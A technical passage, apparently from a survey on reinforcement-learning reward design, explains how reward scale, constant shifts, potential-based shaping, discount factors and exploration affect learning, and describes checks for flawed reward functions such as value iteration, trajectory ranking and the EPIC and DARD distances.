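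Scale also matters if the agent explores by *softmax*, choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is the temperature. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0 and the temperature is 1, the agent picks the better action 73% of the time. Making all rewards ten times as large changes the Q-values to 10 and 0, and the agent then picks the better action 99.995% of the time, so it almost stops exploring. With rewards a tenth of their original size, it picks the better action 52% of the time, which is close to random.

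SAC is also sensitive to the scale of the reward, because it maximises the reward r plus τ times the policy's entropy H, a measure of how random the policy is. Since kr + τH = k(r + (τ/k)H), multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing τ by ten. Dierkes and colleagues therefore included the reward scale in their search for SAC on two walking tasks. Some versions of SAC adjust τ during training to keep the entropy near a target, which cancels much of this effect.

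Many implementations of DQN and DDQN clip errors, so that an error of up to 1 counts in full and anything larger counts as 1. If rewards become 100 times as large, an error of 0.5 becomes 50 but counts as 1, so the network has to change its output 100 times as much with a gradient only twice as large. The common Adam optimiser has a similar effect, because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. With such a learner, large rewards may require a higher learning rate, which is the opposite of the conjecture. The conjecture makes more sense for plain gradient descent without clipping, where one oversized update can disrupt the whole network.

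In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained DDQN to control the population size of a genetic algorithm that searches for a hidden string of n bits. The reward for each iteration was the number of newly correct bits minus the number of candidate strings evaluated, and the task metric was the total number of evaluations, where fewer is better. They then divided the reward by n. This would make no difference to a learner with a zero-initialised value table, but with DDQN the average number of evaluations over ten training runs fell from 644 to 584 for 100 bits and from 2,500 to 2,078 for 300 bits.

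One Hungry Thirsty participant's score with DDQN collapsed after the reward changed from [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] to [−5, 15, 5, 100]. The larger scale may have caused the collapse, but so may the change in proportions. Training DDQN on [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is the second reward divided by 100, would separate the two explanations.

Some learners rescale rewards automatically. PPO works with *advantages*, estimates of how much better an action is than the policy's average. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) describes the common practice of subtracting the batch mean from each advantage and dividing by the standard deviation. Advantages of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do advantages of 10, 20 and 30. But the network that estimates returns still has to fit the larger numbers. In five simulated robot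 tasks, normalising advantages improved PPO's tuned performance but also made PPO gain more from separate tuning for each task.

A cruder method is to keep only the sign of each reward, which is standard for Atari games according to *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025). This makes scale irrelevant but can erase distinctions that the design depends on. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found, [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], would become [−1, −1, 1, 1], which no longer depends on thirst. The participant's [−5, 15, 5, 100] would become [−1, 1, 1, 1], which gives the same reward for standing at the water as for eating.

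### Adding a constant to every reward

In a continuing task, one that never ends, adding b to every reward raises the return of every policy by b + γb + γ²b + …, or b/(1 − γ). The ranking of policies stays the same, but learning may not. Suppose one agent trains on R, and its table starts lower by b/(1 − γ) than the table of a second agent, which trains on R + b. The second agent's target for an update is

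$$r + b + \gamma \max_a \Big[Q(s',a) + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}\Big] = r + \gamma \max_a Q(s',a) + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

where Q is the first agent's table. The gap of b/(1 − γ) therefore survives every update. It is the same for all actions, so both agents always make the same choices. Adding b to every reward is equivalent to starting the Q-values lower by b/(1 − γ).

A shift of −0.1 therefore acts like initial values of +10 if γ is 0.99, +0.5 if γ is 0.8 and +0.2 if γ is 0.5. High initial values encourage exploration, because trying an action and getting less than its estimated value lowers that estimate and makes the untried actions look better. If a designer tests a small penalty at γ = 0.8 and then switches to 0.99, the equivalent initial values become 20 times as large, even though the reward hasn't changed.

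This sheds light on [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the reward function that did well at all three discount factors in Hungry Thirsty. It equals 0.55 × [0, 0, 1, 1] − 0.05. For a table that starts at zero, the factor of 0.55 has no effect, so this reward is just the task metric with slightly optimistic initial values. (Hungry Thirsty stops after 200 steps, but the agent can't see the clock, so the equivalence should hold closely.)

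The same arithmetic may explain why [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] did far better at γ = 0.8 than at γ = 0.99. It equals [0, 0, 0, 1.1] − 1, so using it is like using [0, 0, 0, 1.1] with initial values of +5 at γ = 0.8 and +100 at γ = 0.99. With rewards of [0, 0, 0, 1.1], an agent that eats on 60 of 200 steps earns about 0.3 per step, for a discounted return of about 1.5 at γ = 0.8 and 30 at γ = 0.99. Both initial values are too high by the same factor, but the one at γ = 0.99 falls much more slowly. While an agent finds no food, each update multiplies an entry by about 1 − α(1 − γ), which at a learning rate of 0.05 is 0.99 for γ = 0.8 and 0.9995 for γ = 0.99. If the 400,000 training steps were spread evenly over the 864 entries for 144 states and 6 actions, each entry would get 463 updates. The initial value would then fall from 5 to 0.05 at γ = 0.8, but only from 100 to 79 at γ = 0.99, so the agent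 with the higher discount factor would still be trying everything when training ended. This explanation correctly predicts which discount factor does better, but real agents don't spread their steps evenly, and Booth and colleagues didn't test it.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to neural networks, whose outputs usually start near zero. Shifting every reward down makes the network's untrained estimates too high, so the agent explores. Shifting every reward up makes them too low, so the agent favors actions it already knows. In the paper's maze, a downward shift helped Q-learning more than a bonus for rarely visited states did.

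Nguyen and colleagues got large effects by shifting the reward for their genetic algorithm. The table gives the average number of evaluations.

| Constant added to each reward | 100 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 681 | 2,584 |
| 0 | 644 | 2,500 |
| −3 | 542 | 1,944 |
| −5 | 552 | 1,835 |
| Near-optimal policy, for comparison | 531 | 1,725 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the gains to better exploration, and the agent's policy did vary more during training with a shift of −3. But their task ends when the algorithm finds the string, and in such tasks a shift can also change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out this oversight in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. For example, if leaving a maze gives a reward of 1 and a designer adds 0.1 to every step, wandering forever has a discounted return of 10 at γ = 0.99,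 so the best policy avoids the exit.

Something similar may have happened with the genetic algorithm. Without a shift, the agent often got stuck on the smallest population, which costs about 2 evaluations per iteration. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Nguyen and colleagues used, the discounted cost is at most 200, however long the search takes. Suppose a much faster policy needs 540 evaluations, spread evenly over 100 iterations, for a discounted cost of 342. The reward for correct bits adds no more than about 50 to either policy, so the slow policy scores higher on the agent's objective. A shift of −5 raises the costs to about 700 for the slow policy and 659 for the fast one, and the fast policy then scores higher. The 100 iterations are only an illustration, but the shift could have helped by correcting a bad objective as well as by encouraging exploration.

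A large average reward causes another problem for neural networks. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a loop of three states in which one step gives a reward of 3. At γ = 0.8 the state values are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At γ = 0.99 they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The differences have barely changed, but the network has to learn differences of 1 or 2 among values near 100. The paper's method subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward, which leaves values of 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

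Wan and colleagues tested reward centring on 21 continuing versions of robot and Atari tasks. Without centring, DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and DQN all did poorly when a constant was added to every reward or when the discount factor was very high. Centring largely removed the effect of the added constant. Performance still fell as the discount factor approached 1, though less sharply, so the discount factor still needs tuning.

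### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Designers usually want to do more than shift all rewards equally. They want to reward progress, as in the example of [0, 0.5, 1, 1], which led an agent to stand at the water and drink. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a safe way to do this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

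$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other addition can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment, and they trace some well-known shaping failures to additions of other kinds.

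In Hungry Thirsty, suppose the potential is 0.5 when the agent isn't thirsty and 0 when it is. With γ at 0.99, the agent gets 0.495 for quenching its thirst, −0.5 for becoming thirsty, and −0.005 for each step it stays free of thirst. An agent that stands at the water and drinks for 200 steps collects about −1 in total, whereas it collected 90 to 100 under [0, 0.5, 1, 1]. The potential-based reward can't be written as a list of four numbers, because it depends on the change from one state to the next.

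The formula contains γ, so changing the discount factor can break the guarantee. If the designer computes F with γ = 0.99 but the agent learns with γ = 0.8, drinking and becoming thirsty again on the next step earns the agent 0.495 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.095 instead of zero.

For Q-learning, potential-based shaping is also equivalent to a choice of initial values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares an agent that receives F with an agent that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. If both have changed their entries by the same amounts so far, the second agent's next correction contains an extra γΦ(s′) from the best entry in the new state and an extra −Φ(s) from the entry it is correcting. These add up to F, so the corrections match, and by induction they always match. In each state, the two tables differ by the same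 amount for every action, so greedy, ε-greedy and softmax agents make the same choices. The constant shift is the special case in which every state has the potential −b/(1 − γ).

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the proof assumes that both agents have the same experience. With a table, this assumption holds automatically because both agents start with the same action probabilities, so the same random numbers give them the same experience. With a neural network, the designer can't set the initial values freely, and correcting the value of one state changes the values of others.

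If shaping amounts to a choice of initial values, its success depends on the learner's existing initial values. Müller and Kudenko demonstrate this in a 25 × 25 grid. They used the true value of each state under the best policy as the potential, which is about as much help as a potential can give. The best actions therefore had a shaped reward of zero and all others a negative one. Q-learning soon found the goal when its initial values were zero, but failed to converge within 100,000 steps when they were −1 or +1. At +1, the agent has to try every action repeatedly before its value estimates become informative. At −1, the estimate for the first action it tries in a state rises above the others, even if the action is a bad one.

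They found a similar dependence with DQN. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step. The agent learned best when the potential added 1 to the reward at each step. In Cart Pole, a cart balances a pole and the reward is +1 per step. Adding a positive constant to that reward made the agent fail.

Policy gradient algorithms, such as A2C and PPO, respond to shaping differently. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that shaping with a potential leaves the expected update of a basic policy gradient unchanged but can make individual updates noisier. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and their returns are 1 and 0. The update to the first action's preference is half the return when the policy takes the first action and minus half the return when it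 takes the second, so it is either 0.5 or 0 and averages 0.25. Shaping subtracts the state's potential from both returns. With a potential of 0.5, both updates are 0.25, so the noise disappears. With a potential of 10, the updates are −4.5 and 5, and the average is still 0.25. A potential that guides Q-learning straight to the goal may therefore do nothing for a policy gradient agent except add noise. A2C and PPO also estimate returns with a second network, so for them the result is only approximate.

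### Changing the discount factor

Suppose an agent can stay where it is and receive 0.1 per step, or walk for ten steps without reward to a place where it receives 1 per step. Staying has a discounted return of 0.1/(1 − γ) and walking has a discounted return of γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), so walking is better if γ¹⁰ is above 0.1.

| γ | γ¹⁰ | Value of staying | Value of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 10 | 90.4 |
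| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.5 | 0.537 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

Walking is worth much more than staying at γ = 0.99, slightly more at 0.8 and less at 0.5. The two are equal at about 0.794. At 0.8 the agent's decision is even closer than the table shows, because an agent that stays for one step can still leave afterwards. Staying for one step and then walking is worth 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.537 = 0.530, only 0.007 less than leaving at once. After limited training, an agent's estimates can easily rank these two options incorrectly. At γ = 0.5, walking would still be worth slightly less than staying even if the distant place gave a reward of 100 per step.

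This also explains why [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] fails in Hungry Thirsty at γ = 0.5. Under this reward function, a hungry agent loses 0.1 per step if it isn't thirsty and only 0.05 if it is. Consider a thirsty agent at the water, with the food five steps away. If it drinks, it loses an extra 0.05 on each of the next six steps, while it walks to the food and takes its first bite. At γ = 0.5, this discounted loss is 0.049, and even receiving the top reward of 1 on every later step would gain at most 0.016, so the best policy is to stay thirsty and never eat again. At γ = 0.99, the extra loss is 0.29, but a single step of eating makes up for it with a gain of 0.51.

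A better algorithm can't fix this, because avoiding the water is optimal for the agent's reward and discount factor. The robust reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] doesn't penalize drinking, so the agent still has a small incentive to walk to the food and eat at γ = 0.5.

A reward function that gives rewards soon after good behaviour is less sensitive to the discount factor γ. Gupta and colleagues use this in a method that automatically blends a designer's hints with the original reward. The method also chooses γ and penalises high values of γ, which favours rewards that lead to good behaviour even if the agent hardly looks ahead.

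### Changing the exploration rate

An agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. Suppose an ε-greedy agent has six actions and must take three specific ones in a row to reach a reward, but none of the three currently has the highest estimated value. The agent takes each action with probability ε/6. At an exploration rate of 0.1, the probability of taking all three is (0.1/6)³, or about 4.6 in a million. At 0.5, it is about 580 in a million, 125 times as high.

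Now suppose the designer adds a reward after each of the three actions, large enough that the agent prefers each action once it has found it. The agent can then find the actions one at a time instead of all at once. At ε = 0.1, it needs about 60 attempts to find the first action. It then takes that action 92% of the time, so it can search for the second, and then the third. The table gives the expected number of attempts, each beginning at the start of the sequence.

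| When the reward arrives | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only after the third action | 216,000 | 1,728 |
| After each action | 197 | 68 |

The denser reward reduces the advantage of the higher exploration rate from a factor of 125 to less than 3. With the sparse reward, a tester who only tries ε = 0.1 may conclude that the reward function is useless, even though it would have worked at ε = 0.5.

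A high exploration rate lowers an agent's score if the test counts performance during training. An agent that knows the five-step route from the water to the food follows it without a mistake 65% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 7% of the time at ε = 0.5. Such a test favours dense rewards, since they let the agent learn at a low exploration rate.

More random actions don't always solve the problem. When Nguyen and colleagues raised ε from 0.2 to as much as 0.5 with their original reward and 100 bits, at most 10% of the policies they evaluated during training came close to the baseline, compared with about 90% with negative shifts. Wiewiora cites a theoretical reason to prefer optimism to random exploration in tasks with a goal. The time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial values are too low, but it grows only polynomially if they are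 optimistic and the environment is deterministic.

Frequent rewards can also be uninformative. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a reward of −1 in every state except the goal, which is dense but gives no information about where the goal is. How much this reward helps depends on the learner. For a Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero, the penalty makes untried actions look better than those it has tried, so the agent searches systematically. For a basic policy gradient agent with a limit of 250 steps, every failed attempt returns −250, so the agent cannot tell an attempt that nearly reached the goal from one that went in circles.

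## Checks to make before training

Some faults in a reward function would cause trouble with any good learner, and a designer can find many of them without training an agent. The easiest check is to run the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran one simulation step with each reward function the language model wrote, and checked that the function took the right inputs and returned finite numbers within 60 seconds. This catches typing errors and divisions by zero, but not a reward for the wrong behaviour.

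### Comparing behaviours by hand

The next check needs only arithmetic. The designer lists a few behaviors the agent could repeat forever, including lazy ones, and works out how much reward each gives per step. In Hungry Thirsty, the lazy option is to stand at the water and drink.

One participant in the study by Booth and colleagues chose the reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which rewards an agent for doing nothing useful. An agent that stays at the water is always hungry but rarely thirsty, so it gets 0.45 to 0.5 per step. The function has this flaw even though it gives the best state the highest reward and the worst state the lowest.

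To see whether fetching food is better, suppose the agent has just had a drink and sets off. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and if that happens on the way, it has to turn back. If it reaches the food first, it eats for about ten steps until it becomes thirsty, then walks back to drink. In the 4 × 4 grid, the food and water are between 3 and 9 steps apart.

| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
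|---|---|---|
| Trips that reach the food in time | 73% | 39% |
| Reward from a successful trip | 11.4 in 17 steps | 14.1 in 29 steps |
| Reward from a failed trip | 0.8 in 5 steps | 1.9 in 10 steps |
| Reward per step, averaged over all trips | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Reward per step from staying at the water | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.50 |

The agent does best by fetching the food when it is 3 steps away, but when the food is 9 steps away, the agent does best by staying at the water, with a task score of zero. The two options are about equal at 6 steps. Changing the second number from 0.5 to 0 removes the problem, because staying at the water then earns nothing, while fetching food from 9 steps away still earns about 0.2 per step.

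Participants talked aloud as they worked, and 83% of them set rewards by ranking how good each state is. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards. The participant who chose [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] had noticed the danger, and said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go".

### Solving a small version exactly

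Hand calculation only covers behaviours that the designer thinks of. If the task is small enough, a computer can find the best policy out of all possible ones. The usual method is value iteration, which keeps an estimate V(s) of the best discounted return from each state and repeatedly updates all of them:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

This resembles Q-learning, but the designer supplies the probability of each next state s′, so the agent doesn't need to explore. The result doesn't depend on a learning rate, an exploration rate or a seed.

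Booth and colleagues used value iteration to check the reward functions that their 30 participants submitted. For each of the 12 placements of food and water, they computed one policy from the reward function [0, 0, 1, 1] with a discount factor of 0.99, and another from the participant's reward function and discount factor. They ran each policy for 100 episodes with a fixed random seed and compared the average number of steps without hunger. If the averages were equal, they counted the participant's reward function as valid for that placement.

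| Grid | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 10 of 12 participants | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

More than half of these experienced participants submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least some placements. Changing the algorithm or the number of seeds would not have fixed that, and a better algorithm could have made the score worse.

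A designer whose real task is too large to solve can often solve a reduced version, but that version must keep whatever makes the task hard. The reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] would pass in a grid where the food is never more than 5 steps from the water. The participants' results fit this pattern. For opposite corners, a third of the rewards were valid in the large grid and more than half were valid in the small grid. With 12 and 18 participants, that difference could be due to chance.

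The procedure also has three settings that can give a wrong verdict:

- **The stopping rule.** Booth and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01, which means that value iteration stops once no estimate changes by more than that. At γ = 0.99, the estimates can then still be wrong by almost 1. The scale of the reward matters too. If a designer divides [0, 0, 1, 1] by 200, no estimate changes by more than 0.005 in the first round, so the calculation stops before it has looked ahead at all. It is safer to rescale every candidate to the same largest reward and use a much smaller threshold.
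- **The discount factor.** The designer should solve the task with every value of γ that the learners will use. The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] works at 0.99, but at 0.5 its best policy avoids the water.
- **The pass mark.** Requiring equal scores means that a reward whose best policy gets 99% of the possible score fails along with one whose best policy gets nothing. Reporting the percentage is more informative.

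### Ranking recorded behaviour

For most robots and vehicles, nobody can compute the best policy. A designer can still collect recordings of behaviour, called trajectories, have a person rank them, and check whether the reward function gives the same ranking. Muslimani and colleagues turned this check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is Kendall's τ-b again, but for pairs of trajectories instead of pairs of rewards. A pair agrees if its two trajectories are in the same order when ranked by the person and when ranked by discounted return. Without ties, the coefficient is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs.

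The paper's example is a self-driving car with a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These three returns are in the right order, so ranking them alone would give a coefficient of 1. But the ranking can also include gambles, such as a driver who completes the trip 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. The expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked, so one of the six pairs is in the wrong order and the coefficient falls to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. To fix this, the designer would have to make the return for a crash lower than −90.

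Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. If they don't, shaping subtracts a different starting potential from each return, which can reverse the order of the returns.

People can't rank thousands of trajectories, so it matters how many are needed. In Hungry Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions with 1,200 trajectories and again with small samples. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.83 for samples of 12 trajectories and 0.93 for samples of 25. At 0.83, the two sets of scores put about 91% of pairs of reward functions in the same order.

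The choice of trajectories matters at least as much. These trajectories came from partly trained Q-learning agents with low, medium and high task scores, and the food and water were always in the same places, 3 steps apart. Ranking such trajectories can miss a fault that appears only at longer distances, like the one in [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. A designer should therefore add trajectories from hard versions of the task, and a few that show the shortcuts an agent seems most likely to take.

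Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people by repeatedly asking 11 practitioners to pick the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and the ranked trajectories. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and to 95% when a plot of the rankings was added. The researchers determined which reward function was better by training agents with three algorithms and 18 hyperparameter settings for each.

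The improvement is large, but most of the choices were easy. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger, while agents trained on the better one averaged 30 to 52. In all 11, the worse reward had a positive second number and the better one did not, so a participant could have chosen correctly by checking only that number. The researchers also generated the "expert" ranking from the task metric, so it contained none of the mistakes a person would make. The study supports using the coefficient to reject broken rewards, but it doesn't show whether the coefficient can pick the better of two sound ones.

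*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) presents CARD, a system in which a language model writes and revises reward functions. CARD automates this check by storing trajectories from earlier rounds and training on a new reward function only if it gives the stored successes higher returns than the stored failures. The check needs a way to recognise success. When *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplemented CARD, only the Meta-World robot-arm tasks came with a success signal, and every reward function passed on the other tasks.

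Such a check is also useless if the comparison is too easy. While developing the same benchmark, researchers checked whether each reward function gave an expert policy more reward than a random one. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, and they dropped it. The reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] would pass, even in its worst placement, because an agent that moves at random spends most of its time hungry and thirsty. It fails the check only when the comparison is with an agent that stands at the water. The most useful trajectories for this check are bad ones that a plausible reward might favour.

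### Measuring the distance to a reference reward

A designer who already has a trusted reward function may want to check whether a candidate is equivalent to it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance for this called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes shaping before comparing the two. This is necessary because shaping can change the reward at every step without changing the best policy.

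To remove it, EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random, independently of one another. The formula works because shaping raises or lowers the average reward for leaving a state according to that state's potential. Subtracting the average for the old state and adding γ times the average for the new one cancels the potentials.

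In an example world with two states, 0 and 1, the reward is 1 for arriving in state 1 and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and a designer adds shaping with a potential of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

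The average shaped reward is 5 for leaving state 0, −5 for leaving state 1, and 0 overall. The corrected reward for the move from state 0 to state 1 is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5, the same as for the original reward.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of transitions, meaning single steps from one state to another, and converts it to a distance:

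$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance, because correlation does not depend on scale. In the two-state example, the distance is 0 with the correction and 0.38 without it.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return an agent can lose by following the candidate's best policy instead of the reference's. The limit is 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reference reward, D is the distance between the two rewards, and K measures how badly the sampled transitions match those the two policies make. This limit can be far too loose to use. For Hungry Thirsty with 144 states, 6 actions and evenly sampled transitions, K can be as high as 144² × 6 = 124,416. No policy can lose more than 100 under [0, 0, 1, 1]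 at γ = 0.99, so the formula is only informative if it gives a limit below 100, which requires D to be less than one in a million.

In a maze where the agent must go around a wall, the distance separated good learned rewards from bad ones. Two rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one led to nearly the same returns as the true one, while two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, led to returns about five times as negative. But the researchers also built a reward that was correct everywhere except near one spot that agents seldom visit, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance was only 0.02 when they sampled transitions from random movement, and nearly 0 when they sampled from an expert, yet agents trained on it did as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Only sampling from a mixture of random and expert movement revealed the problem, giving a distance of 0.40.

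EPIC's formula has a different problem, which is that its averages pair every state with every other state. Many of these transitions are impossible, such as a robot jumping across a room, and a neural network reward function trained on real transitions gives arbitrary outputs for them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore propose DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws the next states from a model of the environment. They tested it with a reward that was equivalent to the true one for possible transitions and random for impossible ones. In one environment, EPIC gave this reward a distance of 0.64, close to that of an unrelated reward, and DARD gave it 0.

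DARD also did better with learned rewards for a robot arm. Agents trained on one reward had an average return of 82, and agents trained on another had 33. With transitions from random movement, EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the true one (0.17 against 0.18), while DARD put the better one closer (0.05 against 0.06). However, DARD needs an accurate model of the environment, and the result holds only while the environment behaves the same way. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all the transitions available from a state have almost the same reward, which is common for robots with short time steps. The distance then mostly reflects noise.

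*STARC* (2023) treats such distances as one family, in which the designer chooses how to remove shaping, rescale the result and measure the remaining difference. In the paper's results, changing only the rescaling and the measure could change a method's score severalfold, so a distance means little unless the designer reports all three choices.

These distances may not help much in choosing between reasonable candidates. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the EPIC distance between rewards written by a language model and each benchmark's own reward, and compared it with the task scores of the trained policies. The rank correlation between distance and score was close to zero (−0.08 over ten robot-arm tasks and +0.08 over four other simulated control tasks), though it reached 0.4 in one direction or the other on single tasks. As the search for better rewards went on, the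 robot-arm rewards moved slightly further from the benchmark's own reward.

This doesn't contradict the maze results, because the two tests covered different ranges of reward quality. The maze rewards included complete failures, while the language model's rewards were all fairly close to the reference. For the robot arm, their distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The study also kept only the best reward from each round, which narrowed the range further. It sampled transitions from competent policies, so the distance is little guide to the rewards that a beginner would encounter. EPIC can identify a badly wrong reward, but designers shouldn't use it to rank rewards without such serious faults.

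### Testing the task metric with scripted policies

All of these checks assume that the task metric is right. The designer can test the metric by running a few simple policies that clearly don't do the task and seeing what they score. In Hungry Thirsty, an agent that stands at the water scores 0. One that stands at the food eats for about ten steps, then becomes thirsty and never eats again. The best policy averages about 96 steps in the placement that Muslimani and colleagues used, so the metric passes this test.

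The walking and crawling rewards used in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* fail this test, as the hopping and rocking policies showed. Both rewards come from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. The walking reward multiplies terms for an upright posture, a forward speed near 1 metre per second and low effort, but a robot can satisfy all three without taking a normal step.

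If the nine unnatural trained policies were the only evidence, the learning algorithm might have found something very unusual. But a person wrote the hopping policy on purpose, so the fault must be in the reward.

Watching videos of trained policies is a useful additional check, but it can miss faults such as excessive force, so a designer who cares about force, speed or energy should measure them directly. In a task where a robot arm scratches a patient's itch, one policy scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Raters' judgements of task completion had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score for the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 for tasks that involve helping a patient.

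### Whether a learner can use the reward

A reward that fails these checks can still be the best one for a limited agent. In a study by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, a simulated bird found the most worms when it was rewarded mostly for novelty, even though the best possible policy for that reward might find few worms. A designer who keeps such a reward is relying on the agent's limits, and should repeat the checks if the agent improves.

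A reward can pass these checks and still be useless in practice. The reward function [0, 0, 1, 1] is the task metric itself, so its EPIC distance from the metric is 0. It is also valid in every placement, but it wasn't among the nine best rewards for DDQN. An agent that explores too little may also never find a valid reward that arrives only after several correct actions in a row.

EPIC is designed to ignore reward scale and shaping because they don't affect the best policy, but they can greatly affect learning. When Nguyen and colleagues divided their reward by 300, the best policy and the ranking of trajectories stayed the same, and the EPIC distance between the old and new rewards was 0. Yet DDQN did better with the smaller reward. They could have found this difference only by training, and training showed it only for DDQN.

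## Choosing the algorithms and hyperparameter settings

A training test only measures how well a reward function works with the learners in the test. Before seeing any scores, the tester should therefore list the learners that people will use with the reward function. A company that trains all its robots with PPO at two discount factors would list two learners. Someone publishing a reward function for unknown users needs a much longer list.

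### Which algorithms to include

A longer list should contain algorithms that learn in different ways. *Value-based* algorithms such as Q-learning and DDQN estimate how good each action is and usually take the best one. *Policy-gradient* algorithms such as A2C and PPO directly adjust the probability of each action. Algorithms also differ in how they use experience. An *on-policy* algorithm learns from the experience its current policy has just collected and then discards it, while an *off-policy* algorithm can store experience and reuse it much later.

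| Algorithm | What it learns | Experience it learns from | Actions it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | Values of actions | Old and new | A finite list |
| A2C, PPO | A policy, with a second network that estimates returns | New only | A finite list or continuous |
| SAC | A policy, with other networks that estimate the values of actions | Old and new | Continuous, in its standard form |

Reusing old experience matters most for rewards that the agent seldom receives. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) trains agents with both PPO and SAC. Its PPO goes through each batch of experience 15 times and then discards it. Its SAC draws 512 stored steps after each new one, so it uses each step about 500 times on average. If an agent reaches the goal once by luck, SAC can learn from that success far more often than PPO, which may make a rare reward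 look much better with SAC.

The same two learners also use different discount factors, 0.8 for PPO and 0.99 for SAC, so SAC gives distant rewards much more weight. If a reward function does well with SAC and badly with PPO, a tester can't tell whether the algorithm or the discount factor is responsible. Running both algorithms at both discount factors would separate the two explanations.

A tester who can run only two algorithms should pick two of different types. In Hungry Thirsty, the best reward functions for PPO overlapped more with those for A2C than with those for DDQN, so adding DDQN to a test with PPO gives more new information than adding A2C.

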